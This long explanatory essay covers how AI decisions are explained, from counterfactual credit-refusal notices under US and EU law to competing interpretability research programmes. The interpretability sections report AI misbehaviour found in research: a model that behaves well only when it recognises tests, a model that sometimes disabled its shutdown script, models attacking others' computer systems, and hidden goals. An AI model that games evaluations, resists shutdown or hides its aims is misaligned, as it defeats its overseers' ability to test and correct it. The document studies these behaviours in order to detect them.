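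We knew which interventions to try because we designed the network. In a large model, backup pathways may operate only in certain contexts, so researchers don't know in advance which interventions would reveal them. The surviving circuit also contains every internal unit in the network. Tests that rule out every wrong explanation may rule out every simplification as well. That would leave something like the complete record of calculations that Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the "straightforward explanation".

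Geiger and colleagues propose a different requirement, that a good explanation should also predict what the network will do in new situations. They accept that, with an unrestricted mapping, every network carries out every algorithm in a minimal sense, but they deny that this makes every algorithm a good explanation. For example, if a child can compare pairs of shapes and faces by the expected algorithm, and can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, she should also be able to compare pairs of arrows. They cite evidence that finding causal variables with linear mappings helps predict how language models handle new variants of a task.

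This would exclude some of the spurious alignments. Sutter and colleagues' non-linear mapping worked on new sentences with familiar names but failed on sentences with names it hadn't seen in training. Researchers therefore have to test explanations on inputs that differ substantially from the ones they used to find them. Nobody has shown that only one algorithm would pass such a test.

A third possibility is that many of the explanations are true at different levels of description. Geiger and colleagues point out that a programmer can correctly describe the same training procedure as gradient descent, as a version of it called Adam, or as Adam with a certain learning rate. In the bank's network, we could treat A and B as a single part that passes on the bureau's record, so we wouldn't need to choose between them. Makou and colleagues' circuits seem to fit this pattern, since their connections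 varied but they did the same copying.

The two algorithms for XOR are harder to reconcile in this way because they describe the network at the same level. We could move to a finer level and report the arithmetic in each unit, but we would lose the simplicity that people wanted from an algorithm. If we moved to a coarser level and said only that the network detects when the bureaus disagree, we would leave out the intermediate steps that made the explanation mechanistic.

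## Does the right explanation depend on who asks and why?

One explanation of a model may be more useful to the person asking than another that is equally accurate. Freiesleben and König argue that the purposes of explanations generally conflict, so an explanation designed for one purpose may leave out what another requires. In their example, someone who wants to reverse a refusal needs to know what she can change, which doesn't include her age. But if she wants to contest the refusal, she may need to know that her age counted against her, because that could be discrimination.

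Suppose the first bank adds a rule that takes 8 points from anyone over 60. A 63-year-old applicant earns £42,000, owes £4,000 and has been in her job for a year. She scores 53, so the bank refuses her. It could send her either of these explanations:

- "We would have lent to you if you had earned £49,000."
- "We would have lent to you if you had been 60 or younger."

Both are true. The first gives her a target but doesn't reveal the rule she might want to challenge, while the second gives her grounds for a complaint but no other way to get the loan. A method designed for recourse, which means helping people get a different result next time, would normally leave age out of its search, so it would not produce the second sentence.

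### Could one fuller explanation serve both purposes?

The bank could send both sentences. The conflict is between two explanations that each mention one change, so a slightly longer letter removes it. Listing several options also removes most of the conflict that Fokkema and colleagues found between recourse and robustness. The formula is so short that the bank could even print it in full, and the applicant could work out both sentences herself.

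This is harder with a network that has hundreds of inputs, because it has far too many counterfactuals to list. Someone has to choose among them, and people with different purposes would choose differently. For instance, the experts in Liao and colleagues' survey cared much more about coverage when the explanation was for auditing a model than when it was for supporting a decision.

A fuller account of the model would also leave out some of what the applicant needs. Good advice depends on what she can change and what else would change with it. For example, the original applicant couldn't have learned from the bank's formula that moving to a better-paid job would reset her years of service. Similarly, whether the 63-year-old has a good case against the bank depends on the law where she lives.

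A fuller explanation can therefore serve as a common source for both purposes, but someone who knows the purpose still has to select from it and add facts from outside the model. Freiesleben and König likewise want researchers to fix an explanation's purpose before testing it. For example, researchers should test a debugging method by whether it helps developers find bugs. Freiesleben and König don't think every paper needs a user study, because deciding what counts as an explanation is a conceptual question. But finding out which explanations work for a particular group does require experiments.

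### Do explanations help people in experiments?

Whether heat maps help people understand an image classifier depends on the task. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2022) reports experiments in which 1,150 people studied a classifier's outputs, with or without heat maps, and then predicted its outputs for new pictures. Heat maps helped when the classifier had a hidden bias and told huskies from wolves by the background. They also helped when it sorted leaves by details that most people wouldn't notice. They didn't help on a third task, where participants had to understand why a classifier failed on ordinary photographs.

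Being able to predict a model doesn't necessarily make people better at using it. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues asked people to estimate the prices of New York flats with a model's help. Participants who could see a simple formula with a few features were better at predicting the model's estimates. But they were no better at relying on it when they should, and seeing the formula made people worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes.

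Explanations can also make people trust wrong answers. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) tested people who judged reviews or answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI system. Explanations made them more likely to accept the system's answer whether or not it was right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) asked people to judge how likely a language model's answers were to be correct. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Rewording the explanations to reflect the model's confidence helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

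An earlier meta-analysis by Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) found that people made better decisions with an AI system and its explanations than on their own, but no better than people who saw only the system's predictions. The benefit therefore seems to have come from the predictions.

Explanations that score well on automatic tests aren't reliably more helpful to people. Colin and colleagues found that a method's faithfulness score was a poor guide to how much it helped people. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen reached a similar conclusion in 2021 about several automatic scores for heat maps. They tested 320 lay people and 11 experts, and found that heat maps were no more useful overall than similar pictures from the training data. When identifying dog breeds, people who used heat maps did worse than the AI system alone.

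One reason may be that a heat map can be faithful without answering the user's question. Knowing which part of a photograph affected the output doesn't tell you whether the output is right. Faithfulness still matters when someone needs the model's actual reasons, as a rejected applicant does. But researchers have to test usefulness separately, and a result from one task may not carry over to another.

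### A purpose written into law

Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an application must send what lawyers call an adverse action notice, which gives the applicant the specific reasons or tells her that she has a right to them. Shanklin and colleagues find two purposes for this requirement in the law's history. It makes lenders less likely to discriminate, because they know they must explain their decisions, and it lets applicants learn where they fell short or spot an error in their records. The same notice therefore has to help applicants both contest a decision and qualify for a different one.

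Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the notice to state the principal reasons. As Chung, Chung and colleagues (2024) note in *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, it isn't enough to say that the applicant failed to reach the required score. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, publishes an official interpretation with more detail. According to the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*:

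- The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored.
- The lender can't leave out any factor that was a principal reason.
- More than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant.
- The lender needn't explain how or why a factor counted against her, so "length of residence" is enough.

The first rule puts faithfulness ahead of plausibility. A lender that marked someone down for the age of her car must tell her so, even if she can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. The second rule would stop the bank from giving the 63-year-old only the explanation about her income. Compared with the average applicant, who has no age deduction, she loses 8 points for her age, 3 for her income and 1 for her time in the job. Age is the main reason for her refusal, even though she can't change it.

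The interpretation doesn't require any particular method of choosing reasons, but it gives two examples. Both pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below an average. One uses the average among applicants who scored at or slightly above the required score, and the other uses the average among all applicants. The two methods can give different reasons even for the first bank's simple formula. Suppose that applicants who just reach 60 points earn £35,000 on average, owe £1,000 and have been in their jobs for four years. The table compares the original refused applicant, who scored 45, with both groups.

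| Factor | Compared with all applicants | Compared with applicants who just passed |
|---|---|---|
| Income | −15 | −5 |
| Debts | −8 | −11 |
| Years in job | +3 | +1 |
| Total | −20 | −15 |

Income is the main reason in one comparison and debts in the other. The choice of comparison would change only the order of the reasons in a notice that listed both, but it would determine which reason she heard about if the bank gave only one.

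The law still requires accurate notices that give reasons, despite two recent changes. In 2025, the CFPB withdrew its guidance on how this duty applies to complex algorithms, according to Shanklin and colleagues. In April 2026, it issued a rule that ended the use of disparate impact under the Act. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026) describes disparate impact as statistical analysis to identify discriminatory lending.

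### How researchers at one bank choose the reasons

Researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo have published a procedure for choosing reasons when the model is more complicated. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, start with a model that predicts the probability that an applicant will default. The lender refuses anyone whose probability is above a chosen limit. The procedure has four steps:

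1. Choose a reference applicant whom the lender would approve.
2. Put closely related features into groups, such as several measures of late payment.
3. Use Shapley values to divide the difference between the two applicants' predicted risks among the groups.
4. Give the groups with the largest shares as the reasons.

The approved applicant is the baseline for the Shapley values. Nair and colleagues measure risk in log odds because people usually fit such models on that scale.

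They tried this on simulated data for 50,000 credit card customers. Their lender refuses anyone with more than a 25% chance of default. The reference applicant's chance is 1.6%, and the two refused applicants' chances are 29.4% and 85.8%. The table gives each group's share of the difference in log odds.

| Group of features | First refused applicant | Second refused applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 59.4% | 30.2% |
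| Recent credit inquiries | 36.2% | 0% |
| Late payments | 0% | 75.7% |
| Balances | 3.9% | −5.5% |
| Use of available credit | 0.5% | −0.3% |

The first applicant would hear about her short credit history and many recent inquiries, and the second about her late payments and credit history. Without grouping, three of the second applicant's four largest shares would have been for different measures of late payment, so a notice with four reasons would have given her nearly the same reason three times.

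*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) points out that when features are grouped, a large share for revolving credit, such as credit cards, could be due to a high balance, a low limit or heavy use of the limit. An applicant would respond differently to each. The Shapley rule doesn't determine which one the notice should name, or which reference applicant is appropriate.

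Nair and colleagues also restricted their model so that more late payments could never lower an applicant's predicted risk. They argue that lenders can't give reasonable explanations of models that violate such basic expectations. So in their procedure, the need to explain refusals affects which model the lender should build.

### Which of these choices does the purpose justify?

Shanklin and colleagues use this procedure to test how far a purpose can settle the choices that faithfulness leaves open. They conclude that the purpose of a notice supports using a reference applicant close to the standard for approval. A notice is supposed to explain why the lender refused someone instead of approving her, and to show her where she fell short. Comparing her with someone who only just qualified does this better than comparing her with an outstanding applicant. Nair and colleagues' procedure allows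 such a reference, but the reference applicant in their example has a risk far below the 25% limit.

Shanklin and colleagues also point out that one of the two official examples uses applicants who met or slightly exceeded the passing score. This is weaker support than the argument about what the notice is for, because the other official example uses all applicants and is equally acceptable.

They find that an explanation's purpose doesn't determine how to treat interactions between factors. In their example, a short credit history and heavy use of available credit raise the log odds of default by 4, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and credit inquiries add 2.5, regardless of the other factors.

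| Factor | Shapley value | Fall in log odds if only this factor improved |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| Heavy use of credit | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Credit inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would list late payments and inquiries, which have the largest Shapley values. But the applicant would gain more by fixing either of the other two factors. If her use of credit was recorded incorrectly, the notice would give her no reason to check it.

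Ranking factors by the second column wouldn't always work either. The second bank's applicant had missed payments on record at two credit bureaus. Correcting either record alone would change nothing, so this ranking would give neither record any weight. Lenders could name interacting factors as a pair, but applicants would need to know how the factors interact, and Regulation B doesn't require lenders to explain that.

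### The right to explanation in the EU

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions based on high-risk AI systems. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect on the person, and she must believe it has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision (*Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making*). Systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026).

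No attribution or counterfactual can show the system's role in a decision. A refused applicant might want to know whether a loan officer reviewed her score or could have overruled it, and the answer depends on how the bank works, not on its model. In *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC also argues that these explanations should be good enough for people to challenge decisions.

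It is unclear whether applicants can use this right yet. The Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026, and the amended *Article 113* doesn't list Article 86 among the provisions that start later. But the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that an amendment adopted in June 2026 delayed the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, which now start on 2 December 2027 for credit scoring. Since Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, a lender could argue that the right has no practical effect until then.

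Günther and colleagues doubt that current explanations of single decisions could satisfy Article 86. They call an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of models that could have produced it. Telling the original applicant that £45,000 would have been enough rules out some models, but the remaining set can be just as complex. By this standard, counterfactuals are uninformative unless we already know something about the model, such as a limit on how fast its output can change.

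This standard seems too strict for someone who only wants to know what would have changed her own result, since she can learn that from the counterfactual. It suits an auditor better, because an auditor wants to learn about the model. One of Günther and colleagues' remedies, stating a whole region where an explanation holds, would help both. The first bank could tell the applicant that it lends to anyone who earns at least £45,000, owes no more than £12,000 and has been in a job for at least five years.

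Europeans also have a right under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. Chung and colleagues describe how lawyers disagreed about whether this right covered explanations of individual decisions. In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) that it did. In that case, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment.

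The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result, in a form she could understand. The explanation was meant to help her exercise her other rights, including the right to contest the decision. A complex formula wouldn't be enough, and neither would a detailed description of every step. The court suggested that it could be enough to say how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or court, which then decides how much the customer can see.

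None of these laws prescribes an explanation method, though each rules out some explanations.

| Law | What the person must learn | How specific it is about methods |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation B (US) | The principal reasons for the refusal | Gives two examples and accepts others with similar results |
| AI Act, Article 86 (EU) | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | Names no method |
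| GDPR, as interpreted in C-203/22 (EU) | The procedure and principles actually applied to her data | Suggests describing the effect of different data |

An explanation can be adequate under one law and inadequate under another. An American lender can give "income" as a reason without saying how much would have been enough. That would probably not satisfy the EU court, because the applicant would not learn how the lender used her income or whether a higher one would have changed the decision.

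## Should researchers seek one complete account or choose methods by purpose?

A lender can choose an explanation method based on what it has to tell the applicant in its notice. Researchers who study large AI models have to decide for themselves what to aim for, and they disagree. Some want a complete account of how a network works, which would come closer to an ideal explanation than anything they have now. Others pick a method for each problem and don't expect an ideal explanation or a universal method.

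### Seeking a complete account

Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, argues in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025) for trying to understand networks fully, partly because a model's behaviour can fit several hypotheses. For example, a model with good aims and one that only pretends to have them may give identical answers. Gao compares studying behaviour to fixing a program by printing a few values at a time, and full understanding to using a debugger, which can show a programmer at once that several assumptions were wrong.

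The other reason is that future models will probably be very different from today's. If developers make a model safer without knowing why their technique works, they can't tell when it will stop working.

Gao also thinks researchers can measure their progress towards full understanding. For example, they can explain when each internal feature is active, predict its activations from the explanation, put the predictions into the network and check whether it still performs as well. Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests of this kind, so researchers use weaker ones.

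Explanations are getting simpler on the weaker tests. A well-known circuit from 2022 used more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, to explain one simple behaviour. Gao's team can explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the team trained new models to have few connections, while the 2022 circuit came from an existing model. Gao hopes this work will lead to a fully understood equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018, but accepts that fully understanding networks may be impossible.

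One reader objected to Gao that AI models absorb more detail about the world than anyone could hold in mind. Even someone with plenty of time to answer a single question about a model would have to show that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model made the answer wrong. If Gao would accept a well-supported but uncertain answer, his aim becomes hard to distinguish from less ambitious ones.

This objection is strong against an account that one person could understand as a whole, and the theorems about complexity also count against such an account. It is weaker against an account that works like a reference book, such as Railton's "ideal explanatory text", in which people look up what they need.

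### Are neurons already readable?

Much of the pessimism about complete accounts comes from neurons that seem to have several unrelated jobs. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons. If so, researchers have to untangle a network before they can study it, which is the purpose of sparse autoencoders. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, who helped discover some of the evidence for superposition, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that he and others misread that evidence.

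The most famous example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, that responded to both cats and cars. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata now thinks it was detecting a V shape they share. He also retrained the classifier with later improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% of those in the new version were. When he made the network smaller, its neurons covered broader concepts, such as all kinds of car, instead of mixing unrelated ones.

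His evidence for language models is more preliminary. He estimates that in Qwen3-32B, about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative sides of a neuron's activation) have one main job, 7% have two related jobs and 2–4% aren't yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project he started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, though it used weaker tools.

Cammarata thinks most neurons that still seem to have several jobs got them by growing. One neuron detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. Growth like this makes it harder to test whether a neuron's jobs are related, because people can find a chain of associations between almost any two things. The best evidence comes from watching the neuron acquire its jobs during training, which Cammarata says he has now done. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages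 depend on what counts as one job.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, partly support him. They looked at what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model adds "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs are unrelated, but the neuron has only one job if we judge it by its contribution. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less, though it could still contribute different concepts on different occasions.

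Other replies suggest that readable neurons wouldn't make a whole network readable:

- In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), researchers writing as inneratom-ai measured how many neurons 23 models needed for each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. Between the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose about twentyfold. A full explanation of one prediction would therefore involve many more neurons in the larger model.
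- Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, agrees that these neurons probably don't store concepts in superposition. But she expects something like it in the residual stream, the shared channel through which a transformer's layers pass information to one another.
- testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, wants to know which texts the Goodfire researchers used. An explanation should predict what a model does with unfamiliar inputs, such as gibberish or malicious prompts, and do so better than someone who has only read the prompt.

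Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. His figure and Cammarata's 90% needn't contradict each other, because knowing what each neuron responds to is much less than knowing how the neurons work together. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that reproduced the outputs of a network with only six hidden units.

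### Choosing methods by their results

Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team once shared Gao's aim but no longer treats it as its main goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's new approach. The team starts with a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, then chooses a proxy task, which is a measurable task that shows whether an explanation gives real understanding or control. It tries simple methods first, such as reading a model's written reasoning, and develops new ones only if those fail.

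The main example comes from Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed misaligned behaviour 0% of the time in Anthropic's tests, because it had become better at recognising tests and behaved well during them. Lindsey's team used a pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's activations that represented awareness of being tested. When they subtracted this direction, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. The team only partly understood the model, and sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method.

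Nanda and colleagues mention that the direction might also have contained concepts related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it would have caused the behaviour it seemed to reveal. They don't think this happened, but a fuller account of the model could answer this kind of question.

Their disappointment with sparse autoencoders was another reason for the change. They spent much of 2024 making the autoencoders reconstruct activations more accurately with fewer active features, but later decided they had learned little from this about whether the tool was useful. They learned more from proxy tasks. For example, they had predicted that classifiers built on these features would work better on unfamiliar data, and this mostly proved false. The autoencoders were still good at finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as a model's hidden goal.

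Sometimes a much simpler method is enough. Gemini 2.5 Pro was given a series of mathematics problems and told that it would be shut down before it finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script. Researchers read its written reasoning and found confusion about which instruction took priority. When they told it that shutdown came first, it always complied.

The main objection is that researchers can succeed at a proxy task without understanding the model. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that notices only when a model openly writes that it should lie. It could do very well on a benchmark but miss every carefully planned deception. They advise researchers to keep looking for ways a method could succeed at the task but fail at the real goal. But researchers who don't know why a method works may not know where to look for these failures.

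This problem is smaller when the proxy task tests understanding directly. One such task is to find the smallest change to a prompt that stops a model from behaving deceptively, which is close to Woodward's standard for a good explanation. The tools did badly when Karvonen, Ong and colleagues set a similar task, so proxy tasks can be hard to pass without understanding.

Another objection is that nobody can tell in advance which research will matter. One reader who replied to the team doubted that Newton or Darwin could have predicted how their theories would change the world. The team agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thinks too many already do. The team's main example partly supports the objection, because Lindsey's team began by wondering what would happen if they made the model think it was in real use. Lindsey also finds proxy tasks helpful for checking a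 result but not for guiding the research.

Nanda's own expectations have fallen further than the team's statement suggests. According to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him, Nanda sees no path to a deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking. The team says only that it can't rule out success with more time and investment.

### Describing models at several levels

Anthropic's interpretability team has also changed direction. Lindsey explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that the team used to focus on breaking networks down into understandable components and describing how these produce behaviour. It now gives more weight to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to describing models at different levels of abstraction.

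One reason is that written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what models do. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The team also has to investigate real incidents, such as models attacking other people's computer systems, and these investigations often depend on knowing what the model was "thinking" at the time.

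The team therefore no longer focuses mainly on finding a complete account, but it still does basic research on how models think and generalise. Lindsey reports that tools that turn activations into text now underlie some of Anthropic's monitors, although they aren't reliable enough to be the main defence.

Descriptions at several levels can all be true. For example, we can correctly describe the first bank's decision as a refusal, a score below 60 or a sum of four numbers. But nobody has worked out how the levels relate to each other in a large network. A description such as "the model suspects a test" may be useful, but it doesn't identify which parts of the network make it true.

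Researchers can still check such a description indirectly. The developers of Natural Language Autoencoders acknowledge on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread that they can't observe whether a model believes it is being tested. So they checked whether the autoencoders' descriptions attributed this belief to the model when they should. The descriptions did so more often for test transcripts than for real conversations, and less often after the developers made the tests more realistic.

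### Keeping several explanations

Researchers could also keep every explanation that fits about equally well. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (Li, 2026) calls this a "Rashomon explanation" and illustrates the need for it with 10,000 simulated credit scores. Each score starts at 850 and gains 2.5 points for every unit of credit history. It loses 15 points for each credit inquiry, 4 for each missed payment, and up to 100 depending on how much of the available credit is in use.

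Li trained five kinds of model on these scores, all of which had low error, and used SHAP to measure each feature's importance. The correct importance is the number of points that one unit of the feature adds or removes, multiplied by the feature's average distance from its mean.

| Feature | Correct value | Random forest | Support vector machine | Multi-layer perceptron | Convolutional network | Recurrent network |
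|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inquiries | 37.5 | 35.8 | 35.6 | 36.5 | 37.8 | 41.8 |
| History | 31.25 | 29.6 | 27.7 | 30.5 | 35.4 | 31.4 |
| Utilization | 25 | 24 | 22.7 | 23.8 | 22.6 | 23.7 |
| Delinquencies | 24 | 22.4 | 22.9 | 23.4 | 25.4 | 22.1 |

The explanations differ only modestly here. Inquiries rank first and history second for every model, and only the two least important features change places. These differences don't show that any explanation is wrong, since each could accurately describe a different model.

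Li's first theorem concerns an explanation that we use to make predictions. Suppose that its average error on the original data is within $\varepsilon_0$ of the true model's, but that for some group of cases its average error is higher by at least $\delta$. If we replace a share $\lambda$ of the data with cases from that group, then

$$\text{error of explanation} - \text{error of true model} \;\ge\; \lambda\delta - \varepsilon_0$$

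For example, if $\delta$ is 0.5 and $\varepsilon_0$ is 0.01, replacing 20% of the data makes the explanation at least 0.09 worse than the true model. So a bank's simplified explanation of its decisions might work well until the bank attracts a different kind of customer.

The theorem doesn't show that a set of explanations would do better. Li combines the set into one final explanation, and the theorem also applies to this explanation if it is wrong about any group.

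Li builds the set with three AI agents based on a language model. One writes explanations in plain language, another uses them to make predictions, and a third revises the instructions to make the explanations and predictions more consistent with each other. The agents repeat these steps until the prediction error and the explanations stop changing. Li reports better predictions and explanations than existing methods on three tasks: predicting which customers would leave a company, how long patients would survive, and what viewers of a live-streaming service would click on.

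These results are about the data more than about any existing model. Li defines a faithful explanation as one that matches the real relationships in the data. Good predictions are evidence of such a match, but not that the explanation describes the model a bank used to refuse someone.

Combining the explanations also hides how much they differ. The two networks described earlier gave bureau 1's record weights of 0.5 and 0.1. The average is 0.3, but reporting the range of 0.1 to 0.5 would show a researcher how little the data constrain the weight. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes a similar case for reporting uncertainty, and mentions a study in which several groups of neuroscientists analysed the same data to answer the same question and got different results.

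A range is less useful to a refused applicant, who needs the weight in the network the bank actually used. But if several circuits explain that network equally well, choosing one would give her false certainty.

### Building models that people can read

Rudin would use models that people can read directly, so that no separate explanation can misrepresent them. Rudin also denies that this always makes predictions less accurate. According to Li, simple models do well enough in credit scoring that lenders still use them widely.

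The argument is strongest for decisions like the first bank's, which depend on a few meaningful numbers. If a readable model is as accurate as a network, the bank gains little from using the network and makes its refusals harder to explain. But people still have to use the readable model well, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people who saw a simple formula were worse at noticing its large mistakes.

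The argument doesn't yet apply to the largest language models. For example, a bank that uses a language model to read applicants' letters can't replace it with a short formula. Nanda and colleagues see some progress on models designed to be readable, but no sign that the techniques will become efficient enough for the most capable systems.

A neural network can be made easier to read without being as simple as a formula. Gao's team trains networks with few connections so that their circuits are easier to follow, and Cammarata's improved InceptionV1 became readable through changes that engineers had introduced for other reasons. If such changes are also practical for large language models, Rudin's approach and the search for a complete account could support each other.

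### Evidence for each approach

| Approach | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A complete account | A capable model works as well when researchers replace its activations with ones predicted from their explanations | Performance keeps falling in this test, however good the tools become |
| Results on proxy tasks | Methods that do well on these tasks also work on later models | Methods pass the tasks and then fail in real use without warning |
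| Several levels | High-level descriptions correctly predict the effects of changing low-level parts | Descriptions at different levels make conflicting predictions |
| Several explanations | The reported range usually includes the results of later analyses | One explanation consistently beats the others on new tests |
| Readable models | They match the accuracy of other models at a similar cost | They remain much less accurate, or grow too long to read |

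The clearest factual disagreement is over how much of a network is readable. Nanda and colleagues think networks have a readable structure that explains the main causes of their behaviour, plus many messy rules of thumb that affect performance. Cammarata thinks most of the apparent mess comes from poor tools and ordinary design faults. Gao's replacement test could help settle this. If explanations of the readable neurons can't reproduce most of a model's performance, then either the explanations are too crude or the remaining neurons matter out of proportion to their number.

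They also disagree about what should count as progress. Gao wants stricter tests of whether an explanation is faithful, while Nanda and colleagues would judge even the most ambitious research by what people can do with it. This is partly because their aims differ. The Google DeepMind team wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and particularly values results in the next two to five, because it thinks very powerful AI could arrive that soon. Someone who expects it much later has more reason to support research that takes longer.

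Neither side wants the whole field to adopt its approach. Nanda and colleagues call full reverse-engineering "one bet among several", and Gao presents it as a gamble that would achieve a lot if it succeeded. A company that has to decide next month whether to release a model can't wait for a complete account of it, but a scientist who wants to know how networks work has no reason to stop seeking one just because a simpler method has passed a safety test.
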